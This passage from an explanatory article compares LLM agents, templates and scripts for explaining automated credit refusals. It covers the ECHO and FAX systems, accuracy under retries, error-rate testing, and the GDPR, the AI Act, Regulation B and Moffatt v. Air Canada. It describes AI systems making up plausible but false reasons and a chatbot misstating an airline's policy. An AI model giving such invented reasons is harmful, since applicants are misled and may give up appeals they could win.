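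XAgent's square brackets are an early, similar design, but they rely on Llama 2 to copy the bracketed text correctly, whereas here the LLM never handles the inserted text. A simpler safeguard is to display the method's output beside the LLM's answer. The agent studied by Bhattacharya and colleagues had charts on the same screen, but it was mostly experienced users who compared its advice with them, so this safeguard does less for the less experienced users, who need it most.

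### Testing the draft or asking the user to judge it

Kim and colleagues' system, FAX, reruns the predictive model to test the claims in a draft explanation before the user sees it. Its explanations of game-playing models became much more faithful, but the tests require extra computation and access to the model. The evaluation had no human participants.

*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the user. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, set to different temperatures, each propose a sequence of functions to run. Another LLM call merges the proposals into one plan. The user sees the plan as a list and can add, remove or reorder its steps before running it. If the plan includes a new prediction, the user can also correct the input values. Afterwards, the user can inspect what each function returned.

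Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct plan will not always produce a correct answer, because the LLM's output varies. They give this as a reason to keep a person involved, so the LLM can try again until the answer is satisfactory. But a user may be satisfied because an answer sounds plausible, and Kim and colleagues stress that plausibility cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

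In an example from the ECHO paper, the three planners were asked why a man named Bob was at risk of heart disease. Each proposed a different plan with a plausible justification, but only one plan would have led to a correct answer. The merged plan happened to match that one. A user who judged the proposals by how reasonable they sounded could easily have picked another.

Retrying can even make the final answer less accurate. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are right, each attempt is independent, and the applicant asks again until she accepts one. "Your income helped" seems odd after a refusal, so she accepts only half of the right answers. The wrong ones match her expectations better, and she accepts 90% of them. The chance that the answer she finally accepts is right is:

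(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

If she accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 80%. Retrying improves accuracy only for someone who rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, which usually requires being able to check them. The data analyst, researcher and education technology specialist in ECHO's usage scenarios might well inspect the functions' outputs, but the applicant probably could not.

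This step has not yet been tested in ECHO. Its designers ran three case studies, on a film recommender, a heart disease classifier and a student performance classifier, but did not edit any plans in them. They left a user study to future work.

### What the law requires of the reasons

The law may require the bank to include some content. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

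An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency then gave her information, including a score, that showed her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case pointed out that the right to information would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information.

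The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual gives this information, for example that a loan of 140,000 would have scored 0.53. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

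Both kinds of conversational layer can fall short of this standard. An LLM agent may make up a convincing reason instead of giving the one the bank actually applied. A template that prints eleven SHAP contributions to four decimal places may be accurate but unintelligible.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require a fully automated decision, so it could still apply if a bank employee made the final decision. It applies only where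 other EU law does not already provide the right.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted shortly beforehand, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

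In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the bank's agent told the applicant that she was refused because she had not been in her job for long, it would violate this requirement, because the model doesn't use that information.

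The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it leaves them some choice in how to select the reasons. One accepted method identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This works well for a scorecard that adds up points, because gaining points on one factor always raises the total. With a more flexible model, a comparison with the average can rank credit history first even though repairing it would not change the score, as the SHAP example showed. To give reasons that are useful as well as compliant, a lender would also need to run the model on edited applications.

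A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told a passenger travelling after his grandmother's death that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the same website correctly ruled this out, and the airline refused his claim. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why the passenger should have trusted one part of the website more than another.

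This was a small claim about ticket prices, and the decision does not bind other courts. Still, a bank should not assume that an accurate refusal letter would excuse a false statement in its chat, such as a promise that an applicant will be approved next year if she asks for 140,000.

These rules require reasons to be true, specific and understandable. A bank can use menus, templates, an LLM or any other dialogue technology that meets those requirements.

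### How many test answers are enough?

A bank that lets an LLM word its reasons needs evidence of how often they are wrong. If the true error rate is p and the test answers are independent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A clean test of 300 answers therefore puts the error rate below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of answers. Other results give these upper limits:

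| Test answers | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the number of question–answer pairs that Nguyen and colleagues report for their faithfulness tests. Even if an agent got a perfect score on a test of that size, its true error rate could still be one in 25. An agent that answers 50,000 questions a year with an error rate of 1% would give 500 wrong answers.

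The calculation holds only for questions like those in the test. If the bank's staff supply the test questions, the result may not apply to applicants who write in slang or ask three things at once. Asking 10 questions 30 times each does not provide 300 independent answers, because the agent may fail on the same questions every time.

The error rate can also be high for particular people even when the overall rate is low, as when GPT-4o mini kept reversing the effect of one range of work experience. Suppose 15 of the 300 test cases involve applicants with no credit history. If the bank finds no errors among those 15, it can conclude only that the error rate for such applicants is below about 18%, so it would need to test many more of them.

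The marking has to be accurate as well. If the checker misses one error in five, the limit for a clean test of 300 rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. The bank also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the LLM or the prompt.

Reviewers can check a small template differently, by reading every text it can produce. The template for the applicant's SHAP result can list three features in 6 orders, with 8 combinations of "raised" and "lowered". That makes 48 texts, ignoring the numbers and assuming that no contribution is exactly zero. One person could read them all in an afternoon, and the review would cover every later answer as long as the template and the code that fills it stay the same. With eleven features and a template that names the top three, there would be 7,920 texts. Reviewers would then check the rules for filling the slots and leave the full list to software.

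Reviewing the templates cannot show how often an LLM misinterprets typed questions. A design that uses an LLM to interpret questions and templates to write the answers therefore needs both a template review and a test on sampled questions. An error in that test would mean that the software ran the wrong command, not that it misreported a result.

### Why not fix everything?

An exact answer also fails if it doesn't address the user's question. The scripted dialogue system from Feustel and colleagues answered a question about the duration of a loan with a statement about its purpose. The system takes its text from a tree of prewritten arguments, starting at a random one of those linked to a feature. Reviewing the arguments beforehand could not ensure that each one would fit the question it was used to answer.

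Suppose the applicant types, "I'm on maternity leave until June. Did that count against me?" A script that recognises only "why" questions might print her SHAP contributions. The figures would be correct, but she could still conclude that the bank had penalised her for taking leave. An LLM agent could check the model's description and tell her that it uses only credit history, loan amount and income, so her leave could have mattered only through the income on her application. This answer is more useful, and the bank can verify it, but a script could give it only if its designers had foreseen the question and written a template for it.

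Mathur and Desai argue that a technically correct explanation can undermine understanding if it is too blunt or comes too early or too late. A template prints the same three contributions for someone who is upset, someone who wants to appeal and someone who only wants to know whether to try a smaller loan. An LLM can start with the part each person asked about, even if code supplies the figures.

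A fair test should therefore count unanswered and misunderstood questions as well as false statements. Suppose that in 300 conversations a script makes no false statements but leaves 60 questions unanswered, while an agent makes 3 false statements and leaves 6 questions unanswered. The agent helps more people, but a false statement may do more harm than an unanswered question. Someone who gets no answer can call the bank, whereas someone who believes a false reason may give up on an appeal she could have won. The bank could reduce that risk by using fixed wording for the decision and the reasons for it, and letting the LLM use bank-approved text to answer questions about what a term means or where to send a document.
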